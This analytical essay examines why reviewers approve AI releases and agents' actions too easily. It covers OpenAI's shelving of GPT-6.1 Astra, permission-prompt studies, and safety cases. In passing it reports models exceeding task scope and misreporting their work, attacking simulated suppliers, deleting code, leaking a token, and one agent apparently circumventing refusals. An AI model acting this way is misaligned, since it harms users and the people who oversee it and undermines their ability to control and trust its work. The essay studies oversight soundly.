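On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company had built it to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex, with less human help than earlier models needed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that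 OpenAI had made the model less prone to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop.

OpenAI gave up a major product just before its annual developer conference, when a launch would have got the most attention. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that no reviewer at an AI company ever refuses anything valuable. But events that summer had changed the downsides of both approving and refusing.

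When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Refusing to release the model therefore meant giving up the improvement from one model to the next, but not OpenAI's place in the market. NASA could likewise reject Starliner because SpaceX's capsule was available.

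A wrong approval would also have been unusually easy to trace. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI had disclosed that its systems had interacted inappropriately with US and Australian government websites. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of test runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may sometimes have realised it was in a simulation. Even so, if OpenAI had released a successor that strayed from its instructions more often, and that successor had attacked somebody, the attack would have been foreseeable.

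The reviewer's model shows how these changes combine. A reviewer with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, who faces a refusal cost of 3 just before a launch, refuses only if the chance of harm is above 80%. If having other models to sell cuts the refusal cost to 1, the threshold falls to 40%. If recent scandals also raise *a* to 9, the threshold falls to 20%. These invented numbers show how the same test results could lead to a release one year and a cancellation the next.

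Pressure from competitors may also have eased. Earlier that month, Anthropic's leaders had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed them. Neither company stopped releasing models, though, so this probably mattered less.

The defects were also bad for customers, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if it cared nothing for outsiders. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do in the harder case of a model that its users loved and that was dangerous only to other people, for instance because it was very good at helping criminals.

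OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have lasted. Between 7 October and 9 November, its *Safety* page listed posts about GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber but none about a release of Astra. In November the company added that it now asks for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), with evidence gathered throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases. Almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which did not identify the two failed evaluations. It is also not publicly known whether the advisory group recommended the refusal or the leaders reached it on their own.

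### Outside reviewers and who pays them

In 2026, bad publicity evidently offset some of the disadvantages of refusing to approve a release, which weakens the premise that nothing outside the company does. But publicity comes after something has gone wrong. An outside reviewer could apply pressure earlier if they could withstand the company's displeasure.

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed published rules for outside reviewers. Anthropic chooses them, but the trust must approve the choice. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The policy doesn't specify who pays them. They can publish criticism, subject to confidentiality, but they can't stop a release. They have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may come after the board and the trust have finished. Anthropic must commission a review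 only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a model capable enough to automate AI research.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. A tester the company never invites back loses work and access, much as an auditor loses a client, while OpenAI loses little by choosing a friendlier one.

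The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so a harsh finding doesn't threaten its budget the way it would a private firm's. But the institute still relies on companies for early access to their models, and it can't block a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched on, even though the institute had watched it attack simulated targets in pre-release tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore an auditor's refusal. If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the accord will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

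Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement the same month, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could see problems before a launch date is fixed, while it is still easy to object. But they would work alongside the people whose work they judge, as Boeing's unit members do, so they would need somebody outside the company to set their pay and protect their jobs.

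SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would in its original form have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen among these bodies, and a certificate would have given them some protection if people sued over injuries. A developer that was refused a certificate could still have released its model without that protection, or taken its business to another certifier, as borrowers can with credit ratings. The attorney general would therefore have had to watch for lenient certifiers and remove them.

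AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This would have usefully made dishonest approvals riskier for auditors, but an auditor could still lose a client by honestly refusing to approve a model.

OpenAI proposed in November that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. It left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play. Such a requirement has little force unless someone has the power to decide that a developer has failed to meet it.

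### Where the comparison with auditors and regulators is weak

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other fields, and AI releases differ from them in important ways. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as reliably as a factory's emissions. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as part of a common yardstick. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement. Two auditors may therefore disagree even if neither was lenient.

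A leading AI company also makes perhaps only a dozen important release decisions a year, and each is different, so researchers won't soon be able to use a study like the one of patent examiners to find out whether the company's reviewers become more lenient as a launch approaches.

The decision to release a model is rarely a plain yes or no. A company can offer the model to a few trusted customers, block certain requests or keep a dangerous feature switched off. Reviewers who obtain such restrictions have done something useful, but a count of refusals would miss it, as it would at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

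A developer who believes that a rival will release a worse model next month regardless has a serious reason to release its own. Patent examiners and judges have no real counterpart to this argument. If one judge refuses a warrant, the police may try another, but the judge isn't supposed to sign because of that. The argument is also very convenient for developers, since it supports what they already want to do, and each can use it about the others.

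Many people joined the safety teams at frontier AI companies because they fear what AI might do. They would deeply regret a wrong approval even if nobody blamed them, and that may be the best protection the public has inside a company. How much it protects the public depends on whether those people make the release decision or only advise on it.

### What outsiders can learn from an approval

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. One company's reviewers approve 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so their approval should lower the outsider's estimate to about 3%. Another company's reviewers, who find it harder to refuse, approve 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Their approval should lower the estimate only to about 8%, so the outsider learns very little from it. The outsider could not easily tell which kind of approval a model had received,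 because both companies would announce the decision in much the same words.

An outsider also needs to know what question the reviewers answered. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic says it will admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risks from competitors' models. Either company could therefore approve a model it considers dangerous if it believes the world would be no safer without that model, so even honest reviewers' approval may not mean that a model is safe.

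The published reasons for a release can be more useful than the approval itself. Outside experts can check whether a Risk Report's argument holds together, and Anthropic gives the full version to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. But they can't easily check evidence the company never collected, and hurried testing produces less evidence. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. When test results are no longer clear, the decision depends more on the judgment of the people making it, and so on the consequences they would face for approving or refusing.

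## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI models as agents may have to approve or refuse dozens of actions a day. A coding agent is an AI model that works on a programmer's computer, editing files and running commands until it finishes a task. Before an action that could have side effects, such as deleting a file or installing software, it can stop and ask for permission. Programmers call this request a permission prompt.

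The agent makes the request, but the user who reviews it also set the task and wants it finished, so the user is partly the requester too. Users who refuse mainly lose time, because the agent waits for their answer and a refusal may leave the task undone. Nobody shouts at them for refusing, and they don't lose clients.

The design of the prompt can make refusing slightly harder. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a request to run a project's tests, with four possible answers. The user can say yes once, say yes to all similar commands in future, say yes and switch to automatic checking, or say no. If the user says no without adding a comment, the agent normally stops working. To keep it going, the user has to type a comment, which the agent receives as the reason for the refusal. A yes needs no comment, so this is a mild version of Utah's rule for judges.

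Claude Code runs many harmless commands without asking, such as listing the files in a folder. Most of the commands it does ask about are probably routine too, but some can do serious harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

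### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. But as with Utah's warrants, nearly all the commands may have deserved approval.

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts a task, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. That may be true, but the gap has other good explanations.

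Rejecting a plan usually produces a better one. The option to reject is labelled "No, keep planning", and Anthropic explains that the user who picks it tells the agent what to change. Someone who likes most of a plan may reject it to fix the rest. In the model's terms, the refusal cost is low or even negative, because refusing gets the user something they want.

A plan also contains more to object to than a single command. Suppose a user would object to 3% of an agent's steps, whether they saw them alone or in a plan. They would approve 97% of single commands. If they rejected any plan with an objectionable step, and the steps were independent, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. A user applying the same standard to commands and plans could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

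Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, since people tend to ask for a plan when a task is complicated. A bad plan harms the user directly, because the agent can spend an hour on the wrong approach, whereas the user may never find out that a command copied a password to the wrong place. If this difference matters, users reject more plans because refusing takes little effort and they soon suffer the consequences of approving a bad one. This would fit the argument that reviewers approve too easily when refusing is harder on them than approving, but plans and commands differ in too many ways for the gap in rejection rates to prove it.

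The 97% also excludes prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Switching off a prompt takes a deliberate decision, so dulled attention doesn't explain this well. These users either found the prompts more trouble than they were worth or trusted the agent enough to do without them.

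### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

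Unlike the Utah study, this one planted a dangerous command as a test, so it measures false approvals directly. The testers approved the command 86.4% of the time, not far below the 97% at which users approve prompts in general. Their answer hardly depended on whether the command was dangerous, so these reviews were close to automatic approval. If both rates applied to the same people, and one command in 500 was harmful, about one in 560 approved commands would still be harmful.

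However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not have destroyed their own projects or exposed their own passwords. In the model, *a* was close to zero for them, so even a small nuisance could deter them from refusing. Some testers may have recognised the danger and let the command through because the environment was disposable. Developers working on their own code would probably stop more bad commands, though the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

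Anthropic also had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it was promoting an automated alternative. Its post announced that auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's commands, would become the default for many customers. Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. However, the company published the raw counts, and the reviewers' 13.6% is too low for a modest bias in the test to have hidden a good performance. According to Anthropic's guide, newer versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode, so the 97% figure describes a way of working that many users have since left.

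The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation can explain this drop, though two other explanations are possible. Effort alone can't, because reading a prompt and refusing it presumably took as much effort at the end of the session as at the start.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers may also have learned to expect harmless commands, since 50 in a row are evidence that the next will be harmless too. By a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, someone who first expected one dangerous command in 20 might reasonably expect one in 70 by then, while someone who started at one in 500 would have moved only to one in 550.

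Habituation during the session can't fully explain the approvals either, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from other work, or they may have decided from the start that reading wasn't worth the effort.

### What nine seconds of reading are worth

Suppose that reading a prompt carefully takes nine seconds longer than clicking through it, that a denial takes 60 seconds, and that the user needs two hours to repair the damage from a harmful command. The earlier formula for the value of looking then gives a saving of q(7,200 − 60) seconds per prompt, where q is the share of commands that are harmful. The user reads only if this saving exceeds nine seconds. The table also gives the value of reading to an employer who would lose 200 hours from the same command.

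| Share of commands that are harmful | Value of reading to the user | Value of reading to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.6 seconds | 360 seconds |
| 1 in 500 | 14.3 seconds | 1,440 seconds |

If one command in 2,000 is harmful, the user approves without reading, because reading all 2,000 prompts would take five hours and save slightly less than two. The user starts reading the prompts when about one command in 800 is harmful, so they do read them at a rate of one in 500.

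For the employer, reading each command is worth 40 times the effort if one in 2,000 is harmful, and it is still worth the effort if only one in 80,000 is. A user who approves commands without reading them may therefore not be lazy or inattentive, but making a choice that is sensible for themselves and very bad for the employer.

An AI agent can realistically cause losses large enough to matter to the user's employer. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped it. The user would have been inconvenienced, but most of the lost work would have belonged to other people.

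In this example, the 60 seconds of bother that come with refusing make almost no difference. Even if denying a command took no time, checking each one would be worth only 3.6 seconds of the user's time when one in 2,000 is harmful. A user who did read a command would refuse it whenever the chance of harm was above 0.8%, so the bother wouldn't stop them from rejecting something that looked dangerous. Users skip the reading because it takes effort and because most of the damage would fall on someone else.

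The time it takes to refuse matters more if careful readers sometimes deny harmless commands. Suppose a reader wrongly denies one harmless command in ten and loses 60 seconds each time, or about six seconds per prompt on average. If one command in 500 is harmful, the value of reading a prompt drops from 14.3 seconds to 8.3, and the user goes back to approving without reading. Making denials quicker would then help, because each mistaken denial would waste less time.

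### How much a careful reader can learn

The example assumes that nine seconds of reading always reveals the danger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn from different kinds of prompt. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asked to send the auditor a file. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

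Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
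| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who got more information made fewer false approvals but took longer to decide. Only 20 people saw each version, and the advantage of organising the facts over listing them is uncertain because its margin of error includes zero.

These times suggest that actually reading a request is less worthwhile for the user than the worked example implied. Replacing the short description with the organised version added 17 seconds and prevented 31% of unsafe requests from getting through. If one request in 500 is harmful and loses the user two hours, the improvement saves them an average of 4.4 seconds per request, before subtracting any time lost by refusing more harmless requests. An employer who would lose 200 hours saves an average of about 110 seconds per request, even if only one in 2,000 is harmful.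 A more informative prompt can therefore benefit the employer while taking more of the user's time than it saves them.

The volunteers probably did better than busy developers would. Reviewing was their only job, so none of their own work was held up while they decided. Half of what they saw was unsafe, which probably also helped, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

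Users can't judge some prompts just by reading them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, ranging from confirmed harm to security flaws with no known exploitation. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to check it, which could take minutes instead of seconds.

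Zhong and colleagues found a permanent loss in 40% of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so this isn't the typical result of a bad command. Still, two hours is much too low an estimate for some users.

### Reviewing code that agents have written

People also review agents' work after it is done. An agent can submit finished code to a shared project as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it becomes part of the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their preprint, *Habituation at the Gate*, covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

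The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rate is far below 97% partly because reviewers can leave comments without approving or rejecting. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth, formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

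The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents' code improved. The makers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they describe as a crucial limitation. They checked that the agents' submissions weren't getting shorter. They also found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell while approval of agents' code rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code, but the same pattern would appear if only the agents' code had improved.

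A statistical model in the preprint linked the rise more to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. This is some evidence against the explanation that the code improved, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the model can't cleanly separate the two effects.

Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments suggests habituation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Comments are also a poor measure of how carefully someone reads, because a careful reader may have nothing to say.

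The median wait between a submission and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. The study suggests that a backlog was growing, which would leave reviewers with less time to read each request. Reviewers who ask for changes also tend to get the same code back to review again, as patent examiners do with applications they reject. The results could therefore reflect the greater burden of refusing, habituation or justified trust, and most likely reflect some of each.

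### What developers say about their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked developers how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

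The interviews support every explanation. One developer with three hours left to deliver something said they would have the agent generate the code and would not read anything. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Both were describing the time they would lose by stopping to look. A third developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation, although it could also be a reasonable conclusion from a long run of harmless requests. Others deliberately relaxed after watching the agent perform reliably several times.

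Three-quarters of the developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If they behave as they say, they are most careful where a mistake would do the most harm, as the model predicts for someone weighing consequences. Habituation alone would make them less careful with dangerous requests too.

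One interviewee said that after they refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking but kept working. They suspected that it had found a way round the refusals. If users come to expect this, they will see less point in refusing, for the same reason that people with little influence object less often.

These are self-reports, and most respondents probably overestimate how careful they are. The 47.7% who say they read carefully are hard to reconcile with the 17% of testers, in a different group, who caught a dangerous command even early on. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The survey's participants were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online forums,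 so the exact percentages may not hold for other developers.

Usage data suggest that some users check fewer individual commands as they gain experience but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share of steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to save time if mistakes are easy to undo, but interrupting does little to help after an agent has leaked a password.

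### Costs, habit or justified trust

There is fairly good evidence that people approve agents' actions too easily, mainly from the planted command, but much weaker evidence that they do so because refusing is more trouble than approving. None of these studies changed only how much trouble it was to refuse. The deadlines, the skipped prompts and the low rate of early catches all suggest that developers are saving time, but they may be saving it by not reading rather than by not arguing with the agent. The worked example suggests that reading usually takes longer than arguing.

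Habituation is the best-supported explanation, because reviewers catch fewer harmful commands as a session goes on. It is harder to tell whether their trust is justified, because nobody knows how often agents propose harmful commands in ordinary use. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, a developer is probably right to approve without checking when a mistake would waste only their own time.

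An experiment could separate these explanations. Developers would work on copies of their own projects, and each would lose part of a bonus for approving a planted dangerous command. As in Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen would change. The experimenters would then randomly vary several things:

- **The cost of refusing.** Half the developers would get a one-click no that lets the agent carry on with other work, and the rest would have to give a reason.
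- **The position of the command.** Everyone would answer at least 60 prompts, with the dangerous one in either fifth or sixtieth place. Changing the prompt's appearance just beforehand could tell fading attention from a learned expectation of harmless commands, because a new design should wake up a habituated reader but gives no reason to trust the agent less.
- **The agent's record.** Some developers would learn, truthfully, that their agent proposes a harmful command once in 50 times, and others that theirs does so once in 2,000 times. People whose trust is justified should read more closely when they have the worse agent.
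- **The size of the bonus.** If a larger personal loss made people catch more, the low rate in Anthropic's test would owe something to its testers having nothing at stake.

Afterwards, the experimenters would ask each developer what the dangerous command would have done. Developers who approved it but can't say probably didn't read it, and those who can explain it must have understood the risk. Anthropic's test can't distinguish these groups because it recorded only whether each person approved the command. A new study would need only about 530 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%. Anthropic hired roughly that many people in total.

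## Ways of evening out the costs, and their limits

The simplest way to make refusing easier is to let people do it with one click. Institutions have also tried making approval harder, exposing bad approvals and sending reviewers fewer requests. Which of these helps depends on why the reviewer approves too easily. An easier way to refuse might persuade an engineer who knows about a fault to speak up, but it won't help much with a developer who approves to avoid spending nine seconds reading each prompt.

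### Charging for approvals

If refusing costs a reviewer something, the institution can make approving cost something too. Suppose every approval costs the reviewer *d*, for instance the time it takes to write down the reasons. The refusal threshold becomes

(b + c − d)/(a + b).

The reviewer with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2 refuses an item only when the chance that it is harmful is above 60%. A charge of d = 2 on each approval lowers that threshold to 20%, where it would be if neither answer took any effort. The charge also makes reading worthwhile again. With 5% of items harmful and k = 0.15, reading leaves the reviewer 0.05 per item better off with the charge, but 0.05 worse off without it.

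The institution has to guess c, the reviewer's cost of refusing, and it can set d, the charge for approving, too high. If refusing is already free and d = 3, the threshold falls to −40%. Approving a harmless item then costs the reviewer 3, while wrongly refusing it costs only 1, so the reviewer refuses everything and has no reason to read any of it.

Adding a cost to approvals is also wasteful when most items are good. In a queue of 1,000 items with 50 harmful ones, a reviewer who reads them all incurs the added cost on 950 approvals, or 1,900 in total, to offset refusal costs of only 100. Removing the refusal cost would produce the same threshold without adding any cost to approvals. A developer who had to justify every command an agent ran would probably switch off the approval prompts, as many users of Claude Code already do.

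Making approval take more effort makes more sense for a few dangerous actions. GitHub makes users type the name of a code repository before they delete it, which takes seconds and makes it hard to miss which one they are deleting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend adding steps like this at strategic points in an agent's work. They base the idea on older research about automation and have not tested it on people supervising agents. Users could learn to type a name as mechanically as they click a button.

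### Safety cases

For large, rare decisions, whoever seeks approval usually has to make a safety case, the kind of argument that OpenAI now asks for. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Anthropic, which has published sketches of what the arguments might look like for AI, says a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages. It doubts that anyone can prove such a system safe mathematically, but thinks a safety case should at least be clear enough to check.

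The requester does most of the writing, which is an advantage over the charge in the formula. A team that expects to struggle with the argument may fix the model first or not ask at all, so fewer bad requests reach the reviewer. Refusing also gets easier, because the reviewer can point to a gap in the argument instead of having to show that the system is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers felt they had to. Ideally, a convincing argument is also harder to write for an unsafe system than for a safe one.

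OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that companies be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

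卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes the procedure. The safety case covers how the developers trained the model to behave and how they contain and monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. The leaders in charge of the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

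These rules change several incentives at once. The performance reviews give leaders a personal stake in avoiding bad approvals, though the effect depends on how much safety counts relative to producing a better model. The dissent report should make objecting less awkward, since its writer has been assigned to object. But assigned dissent may be weaker. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate.

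In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the proposal far better than current practice. But he wanted more people to hold vetoes, including the board and some technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. That would help if senior managers share the same reasons to approve. But as in the example of several veto-holders, each may read less because of the others, unless they agree who reads what. Mowshowitz also doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

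### How the Nimrod's safety case became a formality

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the fleet's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct, and that the accident was avoidable.

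Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so drawing up its safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team that had commissioned the safety case accepted it.

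The safety case took years of work, but the amount of work didn't depend much on whether the aircraft was safe. If nobody checks a document, it can take a lot of work to write and still be as easy to write for a bad system as for a good one. Its length can also discourage checking, because a reviewer who would read ten pages may not read a thousand. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to show that there were none. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises some of the same worry about AI, criticising the way AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from older industries.

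OpenAI has since tied its safety cases to the software that runs its research. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, which checks whether a research job may continue each time the job asks a model for output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job that uses agents needs an approved safety case. This makes the paperwork hard to skip. But confirming that somebody approved a safety case doesn't establish that its argument is any good, and a researcher who can't start a job without that approval has a new reason to press the reviewer to sign quickly.

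The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to release or use inside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before its public release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in those reviews, so the wording allows a model to be approved without the group.

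### Letting people stop the line

Toyota's assembly workers pull an overhead cord when they notice a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. In his 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky factory, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

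Workers at Toyota pull a cord when they suspect a problem. Pulls are too common to embarrass anyone, and most cause no delay, so a worker can report a weak suspicion without waiting to be sure. Because Toyota also did a lot else to improve quality, the quality of its cars doesn't show how much the cord contributed.

The power to stop work is much less useful where people fear using it. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, company policy let any worker stop a job that looked unsafe. An explosion in April 2010 killed 11 people after the crew misread a pressure test. According to the US commission that investigated the spill, 46% of the crew members surveyed a few weeks before the explosion believed that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. That fear may not have caused the accident, because a crew that thought the test had gone well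 would have seen no reason to stop work.

Protection from reprisals also needs limits. If a reviewer loses nothing by refusing, even when wrong, then *b* and *c* are both zero and the threshold falls to zero, so any doubt leads to a refusal. A no-blame rule that covers bad approvals as well as delays still lets reviewers approve too easily. If it cuts *c* from 2 to 0 but also cuts *a* from 4 to 1, the threshold falls only from 60% to 50%.

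Aviation accepts some of that loss in return for information. Under international rules, the purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In The Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation recommends the same attitude for AI. People who don't fear punishment are more likely to explain what went wrong. A company could protect those who report a mistake promptly while still penalising those who sign without reading.

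Some OpenAI staff who were willing to object seem to have lacked the power to stop anything. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. Protection from blame would have done little for these two employees, who had already spoken up, but a right to pause the tests might have helped. OpenAI responded that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

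Reviewers also have to believe the protection is real. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

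When a company dismisses someone who has raised objections and the two disagree about the reason, most of that person's former colleagues can't tell which account is right. People deciding whether to object judge the danger partly by what happened to earlier objectors, so even a justified dismissal can discourage objections if the company can't explain it.

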